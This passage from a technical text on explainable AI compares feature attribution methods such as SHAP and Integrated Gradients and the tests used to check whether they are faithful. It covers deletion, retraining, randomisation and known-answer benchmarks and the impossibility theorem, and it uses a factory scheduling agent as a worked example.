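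Stobert and colleagues explain that the agent responds to the temperature difference between the returning water and the water from the cooling towers. When the returning water is much warmer, the towers can remove the heat without the chiller. A plot of the two temperatures together supports this explanation, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the result. They could test it by raising both temperatures by the same amount, which should leave the agent's decision roughly unchanged.

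Electricity price and weather had very little influence, although engineers usually expect both to matter. Stobert and colleagues conclude that the temperatures inside the system are more important for this plant. But the agent may also have failed to learn to save money when electricity is cheap, which would produce the same small attribution. The weather could also affect the agent indirectly, because it changes the water temperatures that the agent receives as inputs.

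The clearest case of a surprise that deserved more attention is in *Enhancing Runway Configuration Assistant Model*, where Ebensperger, Razzaghi and colleagues explained an agent that recommends which runways an airport should use. Industry practice suggests that wind, cloud ceiling and visibility should matter most. They did at Charlotte and Dallas/Fort Worth, where the agent was 82% and 80% accurate, and the researchers concluded that it was working as expected. However, a high cloud ceiling counted against the explained configuration at Charlotte and in favour of it at Dallas/Fort Worth. The expectation covered only which inputs matter, so the results at both airports met it despite these opposite effects.

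At Denver, the hour of the day also had a large influence, and accuracy was only 53%. Ebensperger and colleagues think local controller practices explain this. They may be right, but an agent that had learned the wrong pattern could produce the same attributions, and the low accuracy makes this a serious possibility.

To check the SHAP values, the researchers shuffled each feature's values among the cases and measured how much accuracy fell. They took the similar results as proof that the SHAP values were accurate. Yet at Denver, shuffling ranked the hour first, while SHAP ranked wind first. Part of the difference may arise because they averaged the SHAP values of the six hourly inputs in each part of the day instead of adding them, which makes the hour look one-sixth as important as it would with the total. Adding the values would correct the ranking, and asking Denver's controllers how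 they use the time of day would help show whether the agent had learned a real practice.

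## Testing whether attributions are faithful to the model

Two attribution methods often rank the inputs of the same decision differently, and an expert's approval can't show which ranking is faithful to the network. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work. Almost always, 22 of them applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree, by which they meant different top features, a different order or opposite signs. All but one thought the sizes of the attributions weren't comparable across methods.

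Krishna and colleagues also measured disagreement among six methods, including on a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset that describes US defendants by seven features, such as age and number of earlier crimes. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' feature rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, so features near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. However, Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients gave similar results on these data, and LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on images when both used large patches as features.

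In a second study, researchers showed 25 participants pairs of explanations chosen because the explanations disagreed. About a third of the reasons for preferring one explanation concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the result matched the participant's intuition. The paper's introduction reports that 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules of thumb or uncertainty, but that figure covers only the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal preferences and five had no clear way to decide.

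Disagreement between methods doesn't prove that one is wrong. The methods applied to criticality gave different numbers because they used different references or divided the interaction differently. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two methods is correct usually makes little sense, because the answer depends on the properties one wants.

Agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are faithful. On the solar-power network, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both gave the previous hour's power use a very large attribution, but only because both used a reference of zeros. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different methods agree more. This might make attributions less confusing for users, but it doesn't show that any of the methods is faithful. A test of faithfulness has to compare the attributions with what the network does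 when its inputs or weights change.

### Deletion and insertion

The most common test, called the deletion test, changes the features to replacement values one at a time, starting with the feature that has the largest attribution, and records the output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly, so a low average output is a good score. The insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores the most important ones first, so a high average is good.

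The table shows deletion applied to the criticality example, where demand is 12 units and the stock lasts 2 hours. The two replacements are the usual state, with demand of 4 units and stock for 4 hours, and a busy product with ample stock, with demand of 10 units and stock for 8 hours.

| Replacement | Order of removal | Criticality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units, 4 hours | Demand first | 6, then 2, then 1 | 2.75 |
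| 4 units, 4 hours | Buffer duration first | 6, then 3, then 1 | 3.25 |
| 10 units, 8 hours | Demand first | 6, then 5, then 1.25 | 4.31 |
| 10 units, 8 hours | Buffer duration first | 6, then 1.5, then 1.25 | 2.56 |

The better ranking puts demand first when the replacement is the usual state, but the order reverses when the replacement is a busy product with stock for 8 hours. Neither result is a mistake, because high demand is the more unusual input compared with the usual state, while the short buffer duration stands out compared with the busy product.

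An attribution can therefore fail a deletion test only because the test uses a different reference from the attribution. The Shapley values of 3 for demand and 2 for buffer duration are correct relative to the usual state, but they rank the two inputs in the wrong order for the second replacement. Calculated relative to 10 units and 8 hours, the Shapley values are 0.63 for demand and 4.13 for buffer duration, which is the right order.

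Using the same reference for both avoids this problem but makes the test less independent. With two inputs, the difference between their Shapley values equals the difference between the outputs in the two mixed states. The deletion test compares those same outputs, so exact Shapley values can't fail it. With more inputs they can, but the test still can't reveal that the shared reference was a poor choice.

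Small changes give yet another answer, which depends on how the changes are scaled. Adding 0.1 to each input makes the buffer duration seem far more important than demand, since criticality moves by −0.29 for the buffer duration and only +0.05 for demand. But 0.1 hours is 5% of the stock, while 0.1 units is less than 1% of the demand. Raising either input by 5% moves criticality by about 0.3. A score can be faithful in one of these tests and not in another, so a test result means little unless it comes with the replacement value and the size of the change.

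The replacement matters for real networks too. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) scored more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, using 11 replacements that included zeros, average values, random noise and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking of the methods changed considerably with the replacement, so a researcher could look for one that favours a particular method.

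They also prove that this can happen with a linear model. If the test resets features to zero, each feature changes the output by its coefficient times its value, so Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients rank the features best. If the test adds random noise instead, only the coefficient matters, so the plain gradient ranks them best.

Insertion gave more stable rankings, but these may mostly reflect how quickly a method makes the images resemble the training data. The test starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, and 80% of the score accumulated while the images were still very unlike the training data. Picard and colleagues found no existing replacement that removed information well and also kept the images close to the training data.

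Deletion uses only the order of the attributions. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a related measure, fidelity, that also uses their sizes. It resets many sets of features and correlates each set's total attribution with the resulting drop in output. Fidelity is a more demanding test, but like deletion, it depends on the values that replace the features.

### Retraining without the top features

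A network's output can collapse after a deletion because the network has lost important information or because the altered input is unlike any it has seen. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced 90% of the pixels in each image at random, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the original drop came from the images being unfamiliar.

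Hooker and colleagues' test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), replaces the pixels with the largest attributions in every training and test image, trains new networks from scratch and measures their accuracy. The more the accuracy falls, the better the attributions. They trained five networks for each setting and compared every method with a random ranking and an edge-detection filter, two controls that do not depend on the classifier.

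Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a variant called Guided Backprop all did worse than the random ranking. Two methods that combine the gradients of many noisy copies of an image did much better than random.

Later work makes these results harder to interpret. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a more serious problem. Blurring attribution maps improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring can't add information about the classifier. On photographs of birds, removing half of the pixels at random left an accuracy of 71% after retraining, but removing one random rectangle of the same total area left only 28%. Methods that highlight compact areas therefore have an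 advantage, whether or not the classifier uses those areas.

Song and colleagues also give a counterexample with two independent inputs, where the correct label always equals the first. Suppose that half of the models rely on the first input and half on the second. A perfect attribution identifies the input each model uses, so in half of the cases the test removes the useless second input, and a retrained model can still predict the label from the first. An attribution that always identifies the first input, regardless of the model, gets a better score because the test then always removes the input that determines the label.

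Redundant information in the factory's inputs causes a similar error. In the example with dependent inputs, the demand formula is 0.625 × demand − 1.5, and high demand always comes with short stock in the two states. A correct attribution gives all the credit to demand. But if a developer removes demand from the data and trains a new model, it can still predict the output perfectly from the buffer duration. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the correct attribution seems to fail the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend removing larger and larger shares of the features, since accuracy should drop once all the redundant ones are gone.

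Retraining therefore measures how much the removed features matter to any model that could learn the task, rather than to the model being explained. It would also take a lot of computation for the factory agent, since testing three attribution methods at three levels of removal, with five repeats, would mean training 45 agents, or simulating between 26 and 54 million decisions. The new agents would also make different decisions from the original and so encounter different situations.

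### Randomising the network

An attribution that reflects what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputing the attributions. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the training images.

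Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backprop barely changed when the weights were randomised, so its maps couldn't have explained what the network had learned. The maps from Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph after several layers had been randomised, but their positive and negative values were scrambled. With the signs included, their rank correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost immediately.

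The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input. The same would happen in the factory. In the first week's data, at least 13 of the 33 inputs were zero in every decision: seven of the inputs for the last product made, and the two demand figures for each of products 3, 4 and 6. Input × Gradient assigns 0 to all of these for any network, trained or random. If the other 20 attributions of two networks are unrelated, the shared zeros alone produce an average rank correlation of about 0.76 when the signs are ignored. When the signs are kept, the average is about 0. A developer who runs this test should therefore keep the signs or leave out the zeros.

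Two replies dispute how much the test can show. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backprop passed as well as the plain gradient did, so the earlier failure may partly reflect the choice of task. That paper doesn't challenge the idea that an explanation should depend on the model. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises using the version of the test that starts at the output layer to evaluate explanations.

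The test is more useful for rejecting a method than for choosing one. An attribution that ignores the weights can't be faithful, but one that changes with the weights can still be wrong. For example, a method that gave each input its true attribution with the sign reversed would pass.

A variant that needs less computation keeps the same network and changes which output is explained. Attributions for product 8 should differ from those for product 5. The signs matter here too, because if only two products were possible, their probabilities would add up to 1, and the attributions for one would be the negative of those for the other.

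Stability tests check whether attributions stay similar when they should. A typical test adds a little noise to the input and compares the attributions before and after. Kiourti and colleagues object that this can measure the network's fragility instead of the attribution method's. In one of their examples, noise that left an image looking the same changed the network's classification about half the time. An attribution ought to change when the classification does. The researchers propose comparing attributions only when both the inputs and the network's outputs are similar.

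By this standard, the jump described earlier is a flaw in Input × Gradient. The method attributed 0 to demand when demand was 9.9 units and 10.1 when it was 10.1 units, although the model's output changed by only 0.1.

### Models and data with known answers

Deletion and randomisation tests don't require knowing the correct attributions, which nobody knows for a trained network. The alternative is to create a problem with a known answer. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, May 2026) did this with artificial tables of 5,000 cases and 20 features. The correct class depended on weighted sums of five features in one task, on nonlinear functions of five in a second, and mostly on products of pairs among six in a third. The remaining features were random noise.

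Katakam trained a neural network on each task and compared five attribution methods, including a new one, AGOP-IxG. It resembles Input × Gradient but first filters the slopes, keeping the patterns that are strong across the training data. The table shows how well each method's ranking correlated with the correct one, and how much of the total attribution went to irrelevant features.

| Method | Weighted sums: correlation | Weighted sums: irrelevant share | Products: correlation | Products: irrelevant share |
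|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 7% | 0.53 | 40% |
| LIME | 0.70 | 17% | 0.23 | 63% |
| DeepSHAP | 0.64 | 16% | 0.47 | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 25% | 0.43 | 53% |
| Input × Gradient | 0.52 | 30% | 0.43 | 54% |

No method came first on every measure. AGOP-IxG led on the two measures in the table, but LIME was better at finding the most important features for weighted sums, and DeepSHAP was ahead by 0.001 on the second task. LIME's results varied most between tasks. It fits a linear model, which suits weighted sums, but on the third task it gave 63% of the attribution to irrelevant features, compared with the 70% they would have received if all 20 features had equal attributions.

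These numbers probably make the methods look less faithful than they are. The correct answers come from the rule that generated the data, which the trained network may not follow exactly. Some labels in the data were wrong, yet the networks reached 100% accuracy on the training cases, so they must have memorised the errors, possibly by using irrelevant features. If so, a faithful attribution should give those features some credit. Katakam counted only cases that the network classified correctly, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

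The definition of the correct answer also favours some methods. For the two nonlinear tasks, Katakam defined it as each feature's value multiplied by the slope of the true rule, ignoring the sign. For criticality, this gives demand and buffer duration half each, because their Input × Gradient values are 6 and −6. The Shapley values of 3 and 2 would count as an error, although they are correct answers to a different question.

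Katakam used ROAR to test the five methods on two real datasets, about incomes and credit card defaults, and the methods' scores differed by at most 0.010. Katakam concludes that all five find comparably important features. That may be right, but the small difference would count in the methods' favor only if a random ranking did clearly worse.

Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, tested whether methods can recover the known functions that make up an artificial model. Their own method scored 0.989, KernelSHAP 0.966 and Integrated Gradients 0.922. In both studies the new method did best on a test its developers designed, so the older methods' scores are more informative.

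Writing the model by hand is safer than training it on artificial data, because its workings are then known exactly. The criticality formula is one such model. A developer can also replace the factory network with a weighted sum of the 33 inputs, where each attribution should equal the weight times the input's difference from the reference. This test quickly reveals swapped columns, a wrong reference or a faulty copy of the weights, but it can't show whether a method works on the real network.

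### Finding out why a method scores better

A new method often changes several things at once, so a better test score doesn't show which change helped. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, November 2026) examines a group of computationally intensive variants of Integrated Gradients. For images, the original method usually follows a straight line from a black reference image to the image being explained, passing through unnaturally dark images. The variants instead start from random noise and follow a curved path created by an image generator. Earlier work had reported large improvements from these variants, but they changed both the path and the reference.

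Kavak and Wachinger tested the two changes separately. They first kept the generator's starting image and straightened the path. For one generator, the straight path did better in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in 3. For another, it did better in 10 and worse in 13, with no detectable difference in the rest. They then paired each image with a starting point generated for a different image. This improved the deletion scores in all 12 settings, so matching starting points to images hadn't helped either.

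The best method, which needed no generator, averaged Integrated Gradients over 16 straight lines, each starting from random noise. It ranked first among 15 methods on 7 of 9 measures, in a comparison covering three image collections and two classifiers. Even so, its total attributions for sets of pixels had a correlation of only 0.21 with the drops in output when those pixels were altered. For the original Integrated Gradients, the correlation was 0.02.

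Part of the method's advantage may come from the deletion tests, which replaced pixels with the average colour. That colour is much closer to the average of the random noise than to black, and, as in the criticality example, the test favours a method whose reference resembles the replacement. But the method also came first on a measure that replaces no pixels and compares the attributions for the correct class with those for another class.

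That measure revealed a flaw in two older methods, Guided Backprop and a relative of it. Their maps often highlighted the object in the picture, so someone judging by eye would probably have rated them highly, but the maps were almost identical whichever class they were supposed to explain.

### Importance and direction

An attribution indicates how much a feature matters and in which direction it pushes the output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, a study from October 2026, tested the two separately on features inside GPT-2 Small, a language model released in 2019. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a network's internal activity as a long list of features, most of which are zero at any moment.

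The researchers trained a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. They used SHAP and other methods to explain the probe. They then increased each of 116 features inside the language model and measured how much the model's preference shifted between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

| Probe and method | Correlation for importance | Correlation for direction |
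|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Neural network probe, SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Neural network probe, Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |

The correlations for importance are weak but unlikely to be due to chance, while those for direction are indistinguishable from zero. Yet the attribution methods agreed fairly well with one another on the neural network probe, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, so choosing a method for its agreement with the others would not have helped in this case.

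SHAP may not account for the whole result, because the attributions explain the probe, but the effects were measured in the language model, which may use the features differently. The factory study has a milder form of this problem, since its attributions explain a copy of the network that sometimes chooses a different product from the original.

The other reason is that the researchers averaged signed attributions over 2,000 reviews. For a linear probe, this average is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's average value in those reviews and in the background data. Both samples contain the same kind of review, so the difference and its sign are mostly due to chance. The probe's plain weights, which don't have this problem, had a correlation of 0.410 with the measured direction.

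SHAP values for individual sentences, which also avoid the averaging, did better than the averages on direction. But when the researchers considered only the features active in each sentence, the correlations were still low, at 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural network. Averaging therefore explains only part of the poor result.

The researchers also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. SHAP ranked an affected feature above an unaffected one 79% of the time when they added a clause expressing an opinion, but only 52% of the time, about chance, when they deleted the one word that carried the opinion. Missing information may be similarly hard to detect in the factory, where the absence of unmet demand for product 5 was a good reason to switch to product 8.

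### Masking tests for agents

XRL-Bench, a 2024 benchmark for explanations of reinforcement learning agents, applies deletion to actions. It masks the features that an attribution ranks highest and counts how often the agent still chooses the same action, then repeats this with the lowest-ranked features. If the ranking is good, the agent should rarely keep its action when the highest-ranked features are masked and usually keep it when the lowest-ranked ones are.

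Counting how often the chosen action changes is easy to understand but imprecise. Suppose product 8 leads product 5 by 4 points, and resetting product 8's buffer duration cuts the lead to 1. The agent still chooses product 8, so the test counts no effect, even though the lead fell by three-quarters. In a close decision with a lead of 0.1, resetting an almost irrelevant input could change the choice. It is better to record the change in the lead as well.

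The count also depends on which actions are common. The factory agent chose product 5 in most of the recorded decisions, and it might choose it again for many masked inputs because it usually does. Both a random ranking and a good one would then seem to leave most decisions intact. Switches should be counted separately, but the first week contains only six.

Masking can also create impossible situations, as the marginal rule does, so the test should reset related inputs as a group. The eight inputs for the last product made form one group, and each product's demand figures and buffer duration form a group of their own.

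### A protocol for the factory agent

Fischer and colleagues didn't test their attributions for faithfulness, but the factory network is small enough that doing so would take little computation. The explained output should be the chosen product's lead over the product just made when the agent switches products, and over the best alternative the software allows when it continues a run. The factory simulation can supply about 200 test decisions, half of them switches, and a separate sample of 100 background situations. If the developers explain a copy of the network, they should leave out every decision in which the copy and the original choose different products.

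The resets use the ten groups of inputs introduced earlier, for the eight products, the fill level and the last product made.

| Test | Control | Stop using the explanation if |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the network with a known weighted sum | The exact attributions | Any attribution is wrong by more than a rounding error |
| Reset the ten groups in ranked order and record the lead | 1,000 random orders, and an order based only on how unusual each group's values are | The ranking fails to beat 95% of the random orders, or doesn't beat the order by unusualness |
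| Recompute the attributions for 20 networks with random weights | The trained network's attributions, with signs | The random networks fit the experts' hypotheses as well as the trained one does |
| Reset each group that the explanation names, one at a time | The direction stated in the explanation | The lead moves the other way for more than one statement in ten |

The weighted sum comes first because it checks for programming errors, which would make the other results meaningless. The thresholds in the remaining rows are judgement calls, so the team should write them down before it sees any results.

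For the deletion test, the replacements should come from simulated weeks that the attribution method hasn't used as background, so that the test doesn't simply reuse the outputs behind the attributions. Ten groups have 1,024 subsets, so testing 200 decisions with 100 replacements each takes about 20 million evaluations of the network, or 20 seconds at a million per second. The developers can then use these outputs to score any order of the groups without running the network again. They should report switches and continued runs separately, because good results on long runs of product 5 could hide failures on the decisions that planners ask about.

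Ordering the inputs by how unusual they are plays the same role as the edge filter in the image tests, because it uses the data but not the network. If stock of product 8 is far below normal, this order puts it near the top whether or not the agent uses it. An attribution that can't beat this order provides no useful information about the agent, even if it easily beats a random order.

The random networks also serve as the control that the experts' check lacked. A random network has learned nothing about criticality or setups, so its attributions should fit the hypotheses only by chance. By luck alone, the trained network's attributions would fit better than those of all 20 random networks only 1 time in 21. If they don't fit better than all 20, the match reported to planners is no evidence that the agent has learned to make critical products. The attributions might still be faithful to a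 badly trained agent, and the deletion test can help determine whether they are.

The last test checks the sentences that planners read. If a sentence attributes a rise in product 8's lead to its low stock, resetting product 8's group to normal should lower the lead. An interaction can occasionally cause a legitimate exception, so a single mismatch is a reason to remove only that sentence, but frequent mismatches justify withdrawing the whole explanation. Until the developers find the cause, planners are better off seeing the agent's choice next to each product's current demand and stock, without attributions.

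## Using attributions to predict the effect of changing an input

A planner who reads that low stock raised criticality by 2 will probably ask what more stock would do. Returning to the usual 4 hours would lower criticality from 6 to 12 / 4 = 3, a drop of 3 rather than the 2 attributed to low stock. The Shapley value gives buffer duration only half of the 2 points that it shares with demand, but restoring the stock removes both points.

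The attribution at least gives the right direction of the effect here, provided the planner remembers that it compares the stock with its usual level, but for a neural network the direction can be wrong too.

### The impossibility theorem

Someone who sees the attributions for one case may want to know whether a small change in one input would raise or lower the output, or change it at all. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; final version 2024) proves that, for SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods, no rule that answers these questions from the attributions alone is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

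Three made-up models, all of which ignore demand, show why. Their outputs change linearly between the values in the table. The case to explain has stock for 2 hours, and the reference has stock for 4 hours.

| Model | 1.5 hours | 2 hours (the case) | 2.5 hours | 4 hours (the reference) | Attribution for stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising near the case | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 4 | +2 |
| Falling near the case | 6.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 4 | +2 |
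| Flat near the case | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | +2 |

Another half hour of stock raises the first model's output, lowers the second's and leaves the third's unchanged. But the attributions are +2 for stock and 0 for demand in all three models, so nobody could use them to tell the models apart.

The example uses all three of the theorem's premises, two of which are that the attribution method is complete and linear. Completeness makes the attributions add up to 6 − 4 = 2. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's attribution depends only on its own function. Demand has no function in these models, so stock gets both points. Integrated Gradients and marginal Shapley values are complete and linear. Conditional Shapley values are not linear in this sense when inputs depend on each other. For example, they gave stock 1.25 points for the demand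 formula, which doesn't use stock. The theorem therefore doesn't cover them, but that doesn't make them a better guide to the effect of changing stock.

The second premise is that the class of possible models includes ones that behave in any way of interest near the case and then change slope elsewhere. ReLU networks meet this premise because, with enough units, they can reproduce any continuous function made of straight pieces. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere. If a linear model gives +2 to a stock that is 2 hours below the reference, each additional hour must lower the output by 1, at any level of stock. The theorem applies only in part if the model's output is known to move in only one direction as stock grows. With a single reference, the attribution then shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

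The last premise is that the reference has some weight outside the range of changes the person is asking about. If the reference were 2.3 hours instead of 4, the attributions for stock would be −0.3, +0.3 and 0, and the three models would be easy to tell apart. If the reference is a set of background data, one situation outside the range is enough to satisfy this premise.

The general proof works like the table. It starts with any behaviour near the case and any attribution, then changes the model outside that range until its average output over the reference produces the chosen attribution. Models with any two different behaviours near the case can therefore share an attribution, even one of zero. This means that an attribution near zero doesn't generally show that an input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a 2021 study of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took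 Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit of a treatment.

"Guaranteed" refers to the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues give two scores to any rule for deciding whether more stock raises the output. One is the rule's chance of being right on the least favourable model whose output rises with more stock, and the other is its chance on the least favourable model whose output falls. A coin toss scores 50% on both, and always answering "rises" scores 100% and 0%. The theorem shows that the two scores add up to at most 100% for any rule based on attributions. A rule could work for nearly every network people train and still fail this worst-case standard, so the theorem does not give an error rate for practice.

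SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy the two requirements in the theorem, so the theorem does not show that the desirable properties of attributions conflict. This is contrary to Sarpong and Commey, who summarise it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together. However, the attributions from these two methods do not reliably indicate the effect of changing an input.

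The plain gradient gives the right answer for small enough changes, even though it is not complete. Its values at 2 hours are +1, −1 and 0 for the three models. For larger changes it can be wrong too, as it was for an extra hour of stock in the criticality formula.

### How often attributions mislead

The worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often the sign is misleading in a simple family of models. In one version, the output is a × x² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the case is x = 1. If the reference values are −0.8 and 0.8, equally common, the attribution is 0.36a − 1. The slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1, so the signs differ whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which covers 31% of the models. The two meanings of a sign do not cause this disagreement, because 1 is above both reference values.

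Bilodeau and colleagues put the share of wrong signs between a quarter and a half. That range holds for references that average zero, as these do, but with a single reference of 0.8, the signs would differ in only about 2% of the models.

They trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets, made up of five tables (wine, credit, chess, proteins and abalone) and three image collections. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time through 20 values, up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the output. They used these outputs to determine whether raising the feature increased the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. They then tried to predict the direction from the signed attribution and the sensitivity from the attribution's size.

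SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, no method clearly beat guessing.

The test for direction put SHAP at a disadvantage, however. It took a larger attribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, whether the feature was above or below its reference. SHAP would often fail this test even on a linear model, where a feature with a positive weight gets a negative attribution whenever its value is below average. Dividing that attribution by the feature's value minus its average would give the exact slope. Integrated Gradients did better with each feature's minimum as the reference than with its average. This fits the explanation, because no value lies below the minimum.

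The test for sensitivity has a related weakness. In a linear model, a feature at its average gets a SHAP value of 0 however strongly the output depends on it. So the experiments partly measure how well a naive reading of attributions works. But people do read them that way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite earlier work that chose which features to adjust by the sign and size of their attributions.

### Can an irrelevant input outrank a relevant one?

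The theorem concerns inputs that can change gradually, such as hours of stock. A separate argument began with inputs that are either on or off. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) start from sets of inputs that guarantee the output, meaning that if these inputs keep their present values, the output stays the same even if the other inputs change. A set is minimal if removing any input from it would break the guarantee. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

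They searched through functions of three and four on/off inputs and found cases in which exact Shapley values rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a smaller example with two inputs.

| Input A | Input B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 (the case) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

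As long as A is 1, the output is 1 whatever B is, so A is relevant and B is not. We compute the Shapley values by treating all four rows as equally likely. The average output is 0.75 when neither input is known, 1 when only A is known, and 1.25 when only B is known.

A: 1/2 × (1 − 0.75) + 1/2 × (1 − 1.25) = 0

B: 1/2 × (1.25 − 0.75) + 1/2 × (1 − 1) = 0.25

Learning A first raises the expected output, and learning A second lowers it by the same amount, so the two effects cancel. Someone who used these values to decide which input to change would pick B, even though changing B has no effect and changing A would move the output to 1.5.

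*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings exist for functions with any number of on/off inputs, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that an irrelevant input can have the largest absolute Shapley value. Létoffé and colleagues also give examples with continuous inputs and an output that never jumps. These proofs show that misrankings are possible, but not how common they are in trained networks.

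One reply is that Shapley values measure something different, namely how far each known value moves the expected output, and B does move it as long as A is unknown. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) support this view in *Null importance*, arguing that "irrelevant" has no single correct meaning and that comparing two methods makes sense only if both use the same one. But Huang and Marques-Silva had pointed out that advocates of Shapley values promised more than this, saying that a feature with no influence on a prediction would get zero. The reply defends the mathematics, but a planner who takes a zero to mean that changing the input would do nothing can still be wrong.

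Zezhen He defends SHAP in a 2025 work by citing its wide use and its part in scientific discoveries. Létoffé and colleagues quote this work and reply that popularity can't establish rigour. They also doubt that experts can reliably catch misleading values when the model is complex.

The critics have changed their diagnosis. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls any tool based on Shapley values for explainability fundamentally flawed, and suggests that the calculation counts sets of inputs that it should leave out. *The Explanation Game* (2025) keeps Shapley's formula and says the flaw is in the value function. It proposes a value function that equals 1 if the known inputs guarantee the output, within a chosen tolerance, and 0 if they don't. With this function, A gets 1 and B gets 0 in the example.

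If an input's exact repaired score is 0, changing that input alone can't move the output by more than the tolerance. A positive score is less helpful because it doesn't show which way the output would move or by how much. For example, neither demand nor buffer duration alone guarantees a criticality near 6, so each would get 0.5, and each would still get 0.5 if demand were 120 units.

Computing the repaired scores can also be hard. Huang and Marques-Silva consider a class of logical circuits for which ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute but deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-complete. A score that is zero exactly for the irrelevant inputs would show which inputs are relevant, so no fast method can compute such a score for these circuits unless P = NP. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about scores that explain the answers to certain database queries.

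The program nuSHAP therefore estimates the scores by sampling. For complex models, it checks the guarantee only against a sample of cases, which may come from the training data. With continuous inputs, values that occur only once cause the same problem as under the conditional rule. If only one recorded decision has a buffer duration of exactly 0.174, that value alone seems to guarantee the output.

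Létoffé and colleagues compared the top features from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.84 for a small dataset about irises and 0.00 for images of handwritten digits, so their conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" is too strong. Low overlap also doesn't show which ranking is better, since the two scores measure different things.

Other repairs drop the Shapley value. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) builds scores from the minimal sets alone. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) adds the requirement that if every minimal set containing one input also contains another, the first shouldn't score higher than the second. In July 2026, Marques-Silva gave an invited talk at the KR conference, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, on the flaws of SHAP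 and the case for nuSHAP.

### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can run the model can change the input and look at the output. For criticality, the answer to the planner's question about stock is in the top row of this table.

| Demand | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 units | 12 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 units | 9 | 4.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 6 units | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

With demand at 12 units, adding a third hour of stock lowers criticality by 2, adding a fourth lowers it by only 1, and losing an hour raises it by 6, so a single attribution could not represent all three effects.

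The other rows are needed because the effect of two changes together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. With demand at 12 units and stock at 2 hours, one more hour of stock lowers criticality by 2, and 3 fewer units of demand lower it by 1.5. Making both changes lowers it by 3, which is less than the sum of 3.5.

For the factory network, a developer could try 20 values for each of the 25 numerical inputs and swap in each of the other seven products as the last one made. That takes 507 runs per decision. Trying 20 × 20 combinations for each of the 300 pairs of numerical inputs takes 120,000 runs, which would take 0.12 seconds at a million runs per second. With a model that needs a tenth of a second per run, the single changes would take under a minute and the pairs more than three hours.

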